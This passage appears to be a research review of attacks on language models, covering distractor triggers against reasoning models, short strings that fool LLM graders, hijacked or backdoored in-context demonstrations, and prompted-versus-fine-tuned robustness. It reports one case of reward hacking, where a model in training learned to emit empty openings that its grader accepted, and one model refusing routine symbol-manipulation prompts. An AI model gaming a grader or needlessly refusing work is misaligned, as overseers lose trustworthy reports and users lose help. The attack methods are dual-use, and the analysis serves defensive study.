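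The team picked three of the successful additions that could follow any problem: a remark about saving money, some cat trivia and a question suggesting a possible answer. They added these to 225 new problems. R1 answered 4.5% of the problems incorrectly with at least one of the three additions, compared with 1.5% normally. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rates were 8.0% and about 2.8%.

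This tripling is the study's best-known result, but it is weaker than it looks. The 4.5% counts a problem as a success if any of three triggers works, while the 1.5% appears to be the error rate for one attempt. Three independent attempts with no trigger would give at least one error on $1 - 0.985^3 = 4.4\%$ of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Real errors cluster on the hard problems, so three plain attempts would give lower rates than these, but much of the tripling could still come from the counting rule.

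The results for single triggers don't have this problem. On R1, the suggested answer doubled the error rate, the remark about savings multiplied it by 1.7, and the cat trivia left it unchanged. Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the cat trivia more than doubles the chance of an error, but their results for these two models don't support that. The numbers are also small, because 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four, and doubling it adds only three or four more.

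The suggested answer is also the most relevant of the three triggers. In one geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 reached a contradiction, referred back to the question's mention of a number near 175, and answered 175, as a student might. This trigger works at least partly by offering false information, so it resembles a misleading hint more than a meaningless string.

Longer replies may be the more practical effect, since they cost more even when the answer is right. With a trigger, 28% of R1's replies were more than 1.5 times as long as its reply to the original problem. The figure was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 17% for o3-mini. In the geometry example, R1's reply grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. But a reasoning model's replies vary in length from run to run, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often repeated runs of the unaltered problem produce similar increases.

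Irrelevant text can do far more damage when it fits the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already reported performance drops of up to 65% from inserting one irrelevant clause into school mathematics problems, as *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts. In a similar test described in *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most damaging additions were quantities belonging to people or things related to the problem's subject. CatAttack's three sentences did much less damage, probably because they were not tailored to the problem in this way.

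The closest evidence on 2026's commercial models concerns altered text, not added sentences. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to mathematics problems, such as rearranging the text along a winding path. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while open-weight models lost much more. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but largely because it refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. If the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro results carry over to added sentences, CatAttack's triggers would have little effect on the accuracy of such models, but this has not been tested.

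### Very short answers that mislead graders

Developers often use a prompted model as a grader. It receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and replies "yes" if the response matches the reference. During reinforcement learning these verdicts serve as rewards, so training can push a model towards responses that the grader wrongly accepts, even if nobody is attacking the grader.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this weakness in LLM graders when a model in one of their training runs stopped solving problems and gave the same stock opening phrase 94% of the time. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of the model's empty responses. The team then tested ten such responses on five reasoning benchmarks. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were words that normally introduce a solution. None contained an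 answer, so every "yes" was a false positive.

| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for grading | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra training on empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

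These rates are far higher than any in CatAttack, but they measure something different, because the short string replaces the whole response and doesn't have to overcome any other evidence. LLaMA3-70B's highest rate came from a single blank space, so no particular token was responsible. This grader tended to output "yes" when it had nothing to grade, although its instructions told it to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The choice of string did matter for GPT-4o, whose rate on GSM8K ranged from 0.3% for one punctuation mark to 53.6% for a stock opening sentence.

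Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Asking graders to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed results, and on GSM8K this raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%. The increase fits their suspicion, since reasoning could let a small grader solve an easy problem itself, but other explanations are possible.

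Training the grader worked better. The grader in the last row of the table was trained on 160,000 ordinary grading examples plus 20,000 opening sentences, all labelled as wrong. The ordinary examples alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, which was most of the improvement.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated the test on somewhat newer graders, though none from 2026. Of the cases that each grader correctly rejected without an attack, at least one of the same ten responses fooled Qwen3-30B on 79% to 98% across four benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B on 33% to 99%.

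Li and colleagues also searched for new strings of one to seven tokens among continuations to which each grader assigned high probability. These strings were fairly natural text that a model in training could plausibly produce. At least one string fooled the grader more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and benchmark. But the pools of strings were large, with 936 in one case, and the median success rate for a single string was 30.3%.

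Appending the strings to an incorrect solution, rather than replacing the solution with them, had a smaller effect. The Qwen and Gemma graders had false-positive rates of at most 23%, and Llama-3.2-3B had 27.5%. Omni-Judge, a specialised grader, reached 58.1%, while two other specialised graders accepted none of the incorrect solutions. Appending is closer to the usual meaning of a trigger, because the added tokens have to make the grader accept a response it would otherwise reject.

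Even the weaker effect can matter in training, where a model gets many chances to find a string that works. With an ordinary Qwen3-30B grader, Li and colleagues saw training collapse into false positives in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned the grader to reject such strings, none of 20 runs collapsed.

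## What happens when the trigger is placed in the prompt's examples?

A prompt for in-context learning has up to three parts: an instruction, a set of demonstrations and the user's query. Most of the attacks described so far add tokens next to the query. An attacker can instead add them to the demonstrations and leave the query unchanged. This is useful to an attacker who supplies prompts, because an application can reuse the same demonstrations for every query, and its users may never see them.

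### Tokens added to every demonstration

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, tested this mainly on film reviews. They appended a short suffix to the text of each demonstration and kept the correct labels. The suffix could differ between demonstrations. The goal was to make the model answer "positive" to every query. They searched for suffixes with a variant of the gradient shortlist that re-tests only a random sample of the promising tokens. This search requires the model's weights, so the attacker in this scenario is someone who publishes a model and also supplies its demonstrations. They used only two reviews as queries in the search and tested the suffixes on 1,000 others.

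The table shows accuracy on negative reviews from SST-2, before and after the suffixes were added.

| Model | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 87.8% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.2% → 42.2% | 81.4% → 19.0% | 82.6% → 0.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 76.4% → 37.8% | 88.0% → 13.4% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.0% → 73.4% | 91.6% → 8.2% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

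With eight demonstrations, all four models called almost every review positive. Their accuracy on positive reviews rose to 100%, so overall accuracy would hide much of the effect. Results were similar on a second set of film reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes. LLaMA-3.1-8B was again only slightly affected with two demonstrations (91.9% to 87.8%) but failed completely with eight (91.4% to 0.0%).

The attack also works with more than two labels. In a news classification task with four topics and four demonstrations, suffixes aimed at "tech" lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the other three topics to 0%, 20% and 0%.

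The experiment has no random-token control, so the only rough estimate of how much damage arbitrary suffixes would do comes from two weaker searches. With eight demonstrations, these left LLaMA-3.1-8B with 68.4% and 84.8% accuracy on negative reviews, so unusual words in the demonstrations are not enough to control that model's predictions. OPT-6.7B was much easier to disrupt, and with two demonstrations the weaker searches lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 31.4% and 25.0%.

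Zhou and colleagues attached the suffixes to sets of demonstrations other than those used in the search and still had high success rates. Suffixes learned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews also worked on SST-2. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which examples an application will use, at least within one kind of task.

### Edited words and planted triggers

An earlier attack changed the words already in the demonstrations instead of adding new ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, inserted, deleted or swapped characters and replaced some words, starting with the words that most affected the answer. Their search needed the model's scores for the possible answers but not its gradients. Each edited demonstration had to stay similar to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between their sentence embeddings.

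The next table gives the results for LLaMA-7B. The success rates count only inputs that the model classified correctly with unedited demonstrations. The last column gives the relative drop in accuracy on new inputs after the team edited the demonstrations so that the attack would work on many inputs.

| Task | Success, 1 demonstration | Success, 4 | Success, 8 | Relative drop on new inputs, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
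| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) | 59.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 72.3% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 41.9% | 44.0% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 42.0% | 78.4% | 90.8% | 50.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 77.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 9.7% |

The success rates assume a strong attacker who knows the query and runs a new search for each one. Edits made this way often failed on other queries, and on RTE, accuracy on other queries was slightly higher with the edited demonstrations than with the originals. Searching over 15 inputs at once made the edits more general, but the relative drop in accuracy on RTE was still only 9.7%. LLaMA-7B also scored just 61.8% on RTE, a two-way task, before the attack, so many of its correct answers were probably close to guesses and easy to overturn. This makes the 100% success rate on RTE less impressive.

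This dependence on the query may explain why Zhou and colleagues found little effect when they used a similar attack for comparison. With eight demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews was 85.8% under the attack, slightly above the 81.0% without it. Their version imitated typing errors and appears to have used the same edits for every query.

Someone who controls the demonstrations can also plant a backdoor without searching for a trigger. In their 2024 backdoor study, Zhao and colleagues inserted a chosen sentence into some of the negative demonstrations, all of them correctly labelled. The model then tended to answer "negative" to queries containing that sentence. On SST-2 with OPT-13B, the attack success rate was 100%, and accuracy on ordinary queries fell by only 1.87%. In a second version, the trigger is a particular template wording, which the attacker also applies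 to the query, so the user's own text doesn't change. The average success rate for OPT models was 95.0% across three datasets. These figures show how readily a model picks up an association from its prompt, but they are weak evidence of how easily a search can find an existing weakness.

### Do more demonstrations mean more exposure?

Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both conclude that models become easier to attack as the number of demonstrations grows. Most of their results fit this, but more demonstrations also let the attack add or edit more text. Zhou and colleagues put a suffix on every demonstration, so a prompt with eight had four times as many suffixes as a prompt with two. Wang and colleagues' search had more words to edit in longer prompts. Neither comparison shows what happens when an attacker can alter only a fixed number of demonstrations and the developer adds more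 good ones.

The attack success rate can also rise when accuracy under attack does not fall. For LLaMA-7B on SST-2, the success rate rose from 41.9% with one demonstration to 56.4% with eight, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.2%. The rate rose because accuracy without an attack improved from 69.0% to 92.2%, so there were more correct answers for the attack to change. On DBpedia, the model did become more vulnerable, as accuracy under attack fell from 28.8% to 1.8%.

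Zhou and colleagues' own results also include a counterexample. On the news task, increasing the number of demonstrations from four to eight raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy under attack from 20.0% to 56.0% on sports articles and from 0.0% to 29.6% on world news. One possible reason is that good demonstrations also make the task clearer, which could sometimes outweigh the effect of the extra suffixes. Another is that the search worked less well in a longer prompt.

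### Clean demonstrations as a defence

If altered demonstrations can mislead a model, unaltered ones might correct it. Zhou and colleagues added a small number of clean demonstrations, either before or after the altered ones. They measured how much of the lost accuracy on negative reviews came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{defended}} - a_{\text{attacked}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attacked}}}$$

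| Model | SST-2, clean first | SST-2, clean last | Rotten Tomatoes, clean first | Rotten Tomatoes, clean last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 58.8% | 34.6% | 65.1% | 20.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.1% | 0% | 86.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 73.7% | 0% | 80.6% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 42.7% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

Putting the clean demonstrations first recovered 69% of the loss on average, compared with 22% when they came last. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models attend mainly to the start of the demonstrations, but they base this on one model's attention maps for single prompts. The order made almost no difference for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the newest of the four models.

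Placing clean demonstrations first can recover some accuracy but still leave a classifier of little use. On SST-2, it raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews from 8.2% to 41.8%, compared with 91.6% before the attack. This defence usually worked better than a filter that removes out-of-place words. The filter recovered 77.6% of the lost accuracy for Vicuna-7B on SST-2 but none for LLaMA-3.1-8B on either dataset.

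As described, the test of the defence was also static and fairly easy, because the clean demonstrations went into the prompt only after the search for suffixes had finished. An attacker who expected them could include similar demonstrations in the search and might find suffixes that still worked.

A developer who has demonstrations known to be clean could use only those. Mixing them with suspect demonstrations makes sense mainly when the developer can't identify or can't remove the suspect ones.

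### A case simple enough for a proof

In language tasks, it is hard to say exactly how one altered example changes an answer. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a purely numerical task. Each prompt contains 40 examples, each made up of a list of 20 numbers $x_i$, called its features, and a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The weights $w$ are the same throughout a prompt but differ between prompts. The model is not given $w$ and has to predict the label of a new list, $x_q$, from the examples.

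The attacker replaces one or more examples to make the model predict a chosen wrong value, $y_{bad}$. Anwar and colleagues tested changing the features, the label, or both.

Their proof concerns a simplified transformer with a single layer and no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. After training on this task, its prediction from $M$ examples has the form

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,\big(x_i^\top W x_q\big)$$

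where $W$ is a matrix fixed by training. This is an average of the labels, each multiplied by a measure of how closely its features match the query. Suppose the attacker replaces the first example and has already chosen its features, $x_{adv}$. Setting $\hat{y}$ equal to $y_{bad}$ and solving for the new label gives

$$y_{adv} = \frac{M\,y_{bad} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\,(x_i^\top W x_q)}{x_{adv}^\top W x_q}$$

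The denominator is nonzero with probability one, so a suitable label almost always exists for any target. By the same reasoning, the attacker can keep any nonzero label and change only the features. Altering a single example is therefore enough to produce any prediction.

A one-dimensional example shows why. If $W = 1$, the query is 1, and all 40 examples have a feature of 1 and a label of 2, the model correctly predicts 2. To make it predict −5, the attacker needs the labels to add up to −200. The 39 unaltered labels add up to 78, so the attacker must change the remaining label to −278. A method that discarded outliers would ignore that label, but this transformer cannot. Anwar and colleagues note that ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, has the same weakness.

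The proof doesn't cover full transformers, so the team attacked those with a gradient search. In an eight-layer model built like GPT-2, changing the features of just one example usually brought the prediction very close to the target, while changing labels generally required several examples. This is unsurprising, since the attacker can adjust 20 numbers in an example's features but only one in its label.

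Adversarial training helped considerably. Anwar and colleagues used a short search to alter one or three examples in each training prompt, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Models trained against three altered examples became much more robust to attacks that altered seven, especially by changing features. Training against changed features also gave some protection against changed labels, and reduced accuracy on normal prompts only slightly. Training against changed labels reduced it somewhat more. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to a finished model worked about as well as using it from the start, which would matter for models that are expensive to train.

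The same experiments separate the two effects that the text studies mix together. Longer prompts made the model more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but length made almost no difference when the proportion was fixed. Zhou and colleagues altered every demonstration, so this result alone would predict similar damage with two, four and eight demonstrations, yet the damage usually grew as demonstrations were added. One possible reason is that an attacker can make an altered number as extreme as they like, while a suffix has to consist of existing tokens. A single suffix may therefore have only a limited effect, so that an attacker gains more from using several.

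Other theoretical work restricts the attacker more realistically. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) summarises a 2025 study that allowed only limited changes to each example and proved that training on prompts with very few altered examples can be enough to make a model strongly robust.

The effect of depth seems to depend on the task and the attack. Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from adding layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, studied examples that are factually correct but resemble the query and have the opposite label. They found that well-trained deeper transformers were more robust against these examples, because extra layers let the model refine its answer in smaller steps.

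Regression is much simpler than language, and Anwar and colleagues advise caution about the success of adversarial training. They also found that attacks on larger transformers often failed on copies trained from a different random seed, so even in this setting, results from one model may not hold for another.

### Newer models and longer prompts

Zhou et al. and Wang et al. tested models released between 2019 and 2024, none with more than 13 billion parameters. In Zhou et al.'s experiments, the larger model was somewhat more resistant to the attack. With two demonstrations, the attack lowered accuracy on negative reviews to 0.4% for LLaMA-7B and 37.8% for LLaMA-13B, but with eight it lowered both to zero.

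The evidence on larger models is less alarming, but it comes from different attacks. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2025) describes changes to the text of demonstrations, chosen for their effect on the model's internal states. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these changes reduced accuracy by up to 10% in the models tested, which included GPT-4.

For 2026 models, the closest test is *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They used 32 film reviews as demonstrations and reversed the sentiment of some, often by adding a negation. They then corrected the labels, so every demonstration was still a valid example of the task. As a control, they replaced reviews with unrelated factual statements.

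| Model | No edits | Half edited | All edited | All replaced with unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |

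The smaller models lost a lot of accuracy and the largest almost none. Unrelated facts reduced accuracy much less than edited reviews did, so disrupting the prompt doesn't fully explain the loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reversals as part of the task and applies them to ordinary reviews.

A few unedited demonstrations protected accuracy well. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 90.9% when three-quarters of the demonstrations were edited, and most of its loss came from editing the remaining quarter. This fits the finding that clean demonstrations can restore accuracy, but the best place for them is unclear. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama-2-7B did worst when these were closest to the query (58.1%), while Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first (85.2%).

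The pattern was similar on logic puzzles, where Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to eight demonstrations and reordered the original facts. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Gemma-4-31B's fell from 85.9% to 84.6%. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no demonstrations, so it depended little on them.

But nobody optimised these edits against the models tested. The results show that large recent models tolerate misleading but valid demonstrations, but it is still unknown what a search like Zhou and colleagues' would find on the same models.

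Sentiment tasks are also an unusual test of in-context learning, because modern models barely need to learn anything from the examples. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.2% in Qiu and colleagues' test. Altered demonstrations can therefore override an ability the model already has. A model might be easier to mislead when the demonstrations contain information it lacks, such as a company's own categories, because it would depend on them more. The attacks on demonstrations covered here also mostly target a single label, so they provide little evidence about longer answers.

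Long prompts are the largest gap in this research. The longest text prompts in these studies contain 32 short reviews, while current models can read prompts many times longer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) measures how well models retrieve facts from long prompts full of similar but wrong material, but it doesn't test altered demonstrations. In *BAM-ICL*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker with a limited budget who alters the first few examples to influence many later inputs. If the regression result carries over to language, a few altered demonstrations among hundreds of good ones would do little harm. The extra length would make no difference to an attacker who controls the source of all the demonstrations.

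## Are prompted models more sensitive than fine-tuned ones?

A prompted model gives an attacker more places to put a trigger than an ordinary fine-tuned classifier does. Published results conflict on whether it also reacts more strongly to a trigger in the same place.

The usual evidence that prompted models are more sensitive comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared their prompt-based RoBERTa-large classifiers with ordinary fine-tuned ones on the same six tasks. Without triggers, average accuracy was almost the same (83.8% for prompt-based, 82.9% for fine-tuned). The table shows how many of each kind's correct answers changed when the team added a five-word trigger. As before, an attack counts as a success if any one of three triggers works.

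| Task | Prompt-based, searched trigger | Prompt-based, random words | Ordinary, searched trigger | Ordinary, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 36.0% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |
| Fake news | 61.8% | 12.8% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Hate speech | 51.1% | 29.2% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 43.7% | 8.1% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 62.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| News topics | 43.9% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
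| Average | 49.9% | 17.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The searched triggers did little more damage to the ordinary fine-tuned classifiers than random words did. With three words instead of five, the triggers did slightly less damage than random words (4.0% compared with 4.8%).

### What the searches could find

Both trigger searches ran on the pre-trained model, before any task training, so the experiment measures which of that model's weaknesses remain after each kind of training. For the prompt-based classifiers, the search looked for triggers that made RoBERTa worse at filling blanks. Those classifiers also answer by filling blanks, so the search targeted nearly the same task.

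The new layer of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier reads the vector at a special token at the start of the input, and it doesn't exist yet when the search runs. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for the trigger $t$ that moved this vector, $\mathbf{h}$, as far as possible:

$$\max_t \sum_{x} \lVert \mathbf{h}(x) - \mathbf{h}(x, t) \rVert_2$$

A trigger can move the vector a long way without changing the classifier's answer. For example, if the new layer learns to use only the vector's first coordinate, a trigger that greatly shifts the second coordinate will score well in the search but have no effect on the answer. Fine-tuning also changed the vector drastically, and the triggers hardly moved it in the finished classifier. Searching for triggers on the finished classifier would have avoided both problems, but the study didn't do this.

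Xu and colleagues concluded only that ordinary fine-tuned models resist triggers built on the pre-trained model. Such models may still have triggers of their own. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found very damaging triggers in task-trained models by searching on those models directly.

The random words may be the better evidence, because they don't depend on a search. Adding three or five of them changed about two and a half times as many correct answers in the prompt-based classifiers as in the others. So the prompt-based classifiers seem easier to disturb, although there was no such difference on the IMDB reviews with five words.

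Some of that gap probably comes from the templates. In the prompt-based classifiers, the added words were always between the text and the blank, and two of the four templates for each task had no wording besides the blank. Classifiers with these bare templates were easier to attack, and attack success rates varied widely across the four templates on most tasks.

Neither kind of classifier in this study was frozen, so the results don't directly cover in-context learning. The closest evidence about frozen models is that the searched triggers became weaker as the number of training examples grew, while planted backdoor triggers stayed effective with up to 128 examples per class. A frozen model has had no task training, which suggests it might be even more vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation.

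### Filtering out odd words

The same study tested a simple defence, a filter that deletes any word whose removal makes the rest of the text more predictable to GPT-2. On SST-2, the filter lowered the success rate of the five-word triggers by 48.2 points, to 14.4%, and reduced clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On hate speech, it lowered the success rate by 33.2 points and accuracy by 5.0 points. It worked less well against backdoor triggers, which still succeeded 79.7% of the time on SST-2.

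With the filter, optimised triggers did less damage on SST-2 than random words did without it. But the test was easy, because the triggers were gibberish and the search did not account for the filter. The filter would probably remove fewer words from triggers that read more naturally, such as those from LinkPrompt.

### A stored test with conflicting results

Other studies have compared the two kinds of training on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Adversarial GLUE*, applying 14 kinds of attack to GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks that includes SST-2. The attacks produced typos, synonyms, rephrasings and distracting sentences, so the set tests robustness more broadly than universal triggers do.

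For the automatic attacks on single words and sentence structure, they altered texts until a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa model made a mistake. They kept an altered text only if it also fooled the other models used in the construction and at least four of five annotators gave it the original label. About 90% of the candidates failed. The abstract attributes this to changed or unclear meanings, but the paper's breakdown shows that most failures had other causes. Between 60% and 80% of candidates were rejected because they didn't fool the other models or altered too many words, and human checks removed roughly half of the rest.

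Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, used AdvGLUE to compare five ways of training ALBERT, a relative of BERT. The models had 64 labelled examples per class, except in the first row. The last column, a further calculation from the averages, measures the loss from the level of random guessing, which is about 44% across these tasks if the labels are balanced.

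| Training method | Accuracy on GLUE | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Relative drop | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, full training set | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | 69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% | 70% |
| Prompt-based, one template plus demonstrations | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 81% |
| Prompt-based, models with four templates combined | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% | 63% |
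| Prompt-based, with extra unlabelled text | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% | 62% |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that plain prompt-based fine-tuning is less robust than ordinary fine-tuning on either the full training set or only a few examples. However, the gap between 36.9% and 35.3% is small. They report that the prompt-based model lost more than the fully trained one on four of six tasks, but their accuracy results show this on three. On one of those three, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the fully trained model lost more when measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

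Ordinary fine-tuning with few examples appears robust mainly because it had little accuracy to lose. On RTE, it scored 56.9% before any attack, not far above guessing. The plain prompt-based model scored 15 points higher on normal text but almost the same on AdvGLUE's altered text.

In the last column, the plain prompt-based model looks clearly worst, but the other two prompt-based methods do better than both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, so using a prompt can't by itself determine the outcome. Combining templates seems to help, but the single-template version also used demonstrations, so the two versions differ in more than the number of templates.

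More training data raised accuracy on altered texts, just as it had weakened Xu and colleagues' triggers, but it narrowed the gap between altered and normal texts only on some tasks. As the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 256, the relative drop in accuracy fell from 39% to 33% on SST-2 but rose from 29% to 36% on MNLI, a task about pairs of sentences.

### When each model faces its own search

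Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. They ran four published attacks afresh on every finished classifier instead of using a stored set. The attacks replace words with synonyms or misspell them, one text at a time. Across three datasets, RoBERTa-base classifiers kept 8 points more accuracy under attack with prompt-based fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning.

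The team also built intermediate versions to find the cause. The table shows accuracy before and after TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and AG News contains news articles on four topics.

| Version | BoolQ, normal → attacked | AG News, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.6% → 28.2% | 94.5% → 42.9% |
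| Ordinary, with a much smaller new layer | 81.3% → 37.4% | 93.7% → 46.7% |
| Ordinary, with the smaller layer trained first | 81.6% → 37.5% | 94.5% → 46.5% |
| Prompt-based, one template | 81.9% → 35.9% | 94.6% → 48.6% |
| Prompt-based, four templates averaged | 82.0% → 42.9% | 94.3% → 51.4% |

Averaging four templates accounts for about half of prompting's robustness gain on BoolQ and a third on AG News. Much of the rest doesn't require a prompt. Shrinking its new, randomly initialized layer made the ordinary classifier slightly more robust than the one-template prompted model on BoolQ and closed two-thirds of the gap on AG News. Raman and colleagues suggest that training a random layer distorts what the model learned in pre-training. When they started from a RoBERTa model with no pre-training, prompting's advantage disappeared.

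These classifiers also depend on their prompts much less than a frozen model does. Replacing the label words with unrelated first names lowered accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point, and empty or random templates worked nearly as well as sensible ones. Fine-tuning can teach a model that "jack" stands for one class and "john" for the other, but a frozen model would have to infer this from the prompt, so the finding may not extend to in-context learning.

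Some of the errors are debatable too. In a check on 250 BoolQ examples, graduate students answered 85% of the original questions correctly, but 74% of those altered to fool a classifier. They suspected that the text had been altered in 29% of the altered examples and 6% of the originals.

Raman and colleagues' results and Xu and colleagues' results can both be right. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained output head, so an attacker who has only the public pre-trained model can find triggers that still work after training. An attacker who can search on the finished classifier may do better against an ordinarily fine-tuned model, whose output layer is new and randomly initialized, than against a prompted one. The amount of training data is a less likely explanation, because Raman and colleagues also found that prompting was more robust with small training sets. On AG News, prompt-based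 fine-tuning on 5% of the data was about as robust as ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The type of attack could matter, though, since replacing words is different from inserting a fixed string next to the blank.

### Frozen models and attacks made for other models

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted the frozen March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with AdvGLUE texts and compared them with the best fine-tuned model on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They then made a second set of altered texts, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three small open chat models. The table gives average accuracy with the simplest prompt.

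| Model | Normal texts | AdvGLUE | Texts made against Alpaca-7B | Texts made against Vicuna-13B | Texts made against StableVicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.7% | 65.8% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 78.2% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 67.4% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 59.7% |

On AdvGLUE, the prompted models lost much less accuracy than the fine-tuned one. But many AdvGLUE texts were chosen because they had fooled several fine-tuned models, which gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 an advantage. Much of that advantage disappeared on AdvGLUE++, whose texts were made to fool other prompted models. On the duplicate-question task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92.2% on AdvGLUE to 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ texts made to fool Alpaca. Some of the altered texts may have changed in meaning, which would exaggerate this drop. Without a fine-tuned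 model's score on AdvGLUE++, it's also unclear which kind of model would do better on it.

The source of the texts can't fully explain the fine-tuned models' low scores. ELECTRA, a fine-tuned model that wasn't used to build AdvGLUE, averaged 41.7% on it, below the 50.2% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. But GPT-4 is also far larger than any of these models and had instruction training, and either difference could make it more robust regardless of fine-tuning.

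Scoring also differs. A fine-tuned classifier always outputs one of the labels, while GPT-3.5 answered outside the permitted options on 2% to 10% of AdvGLUE texts, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 did so on about 1% or less.

A more recent test has similar problems. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) used GPT-4o to disguise mathematics problems as programming tasks, then tested whether classifiers could tell which kind of task each one was. With the mildest disguise, a prompted GPT-5 was right 98% of the time. Two small classifiers, trained on different internal vectors of a frozen Qwen3-32B, were right 12% and 62% of the time. With a stronger disguise, GPT-5 still scored 98%, while both trained classifiers scored less than 1%.

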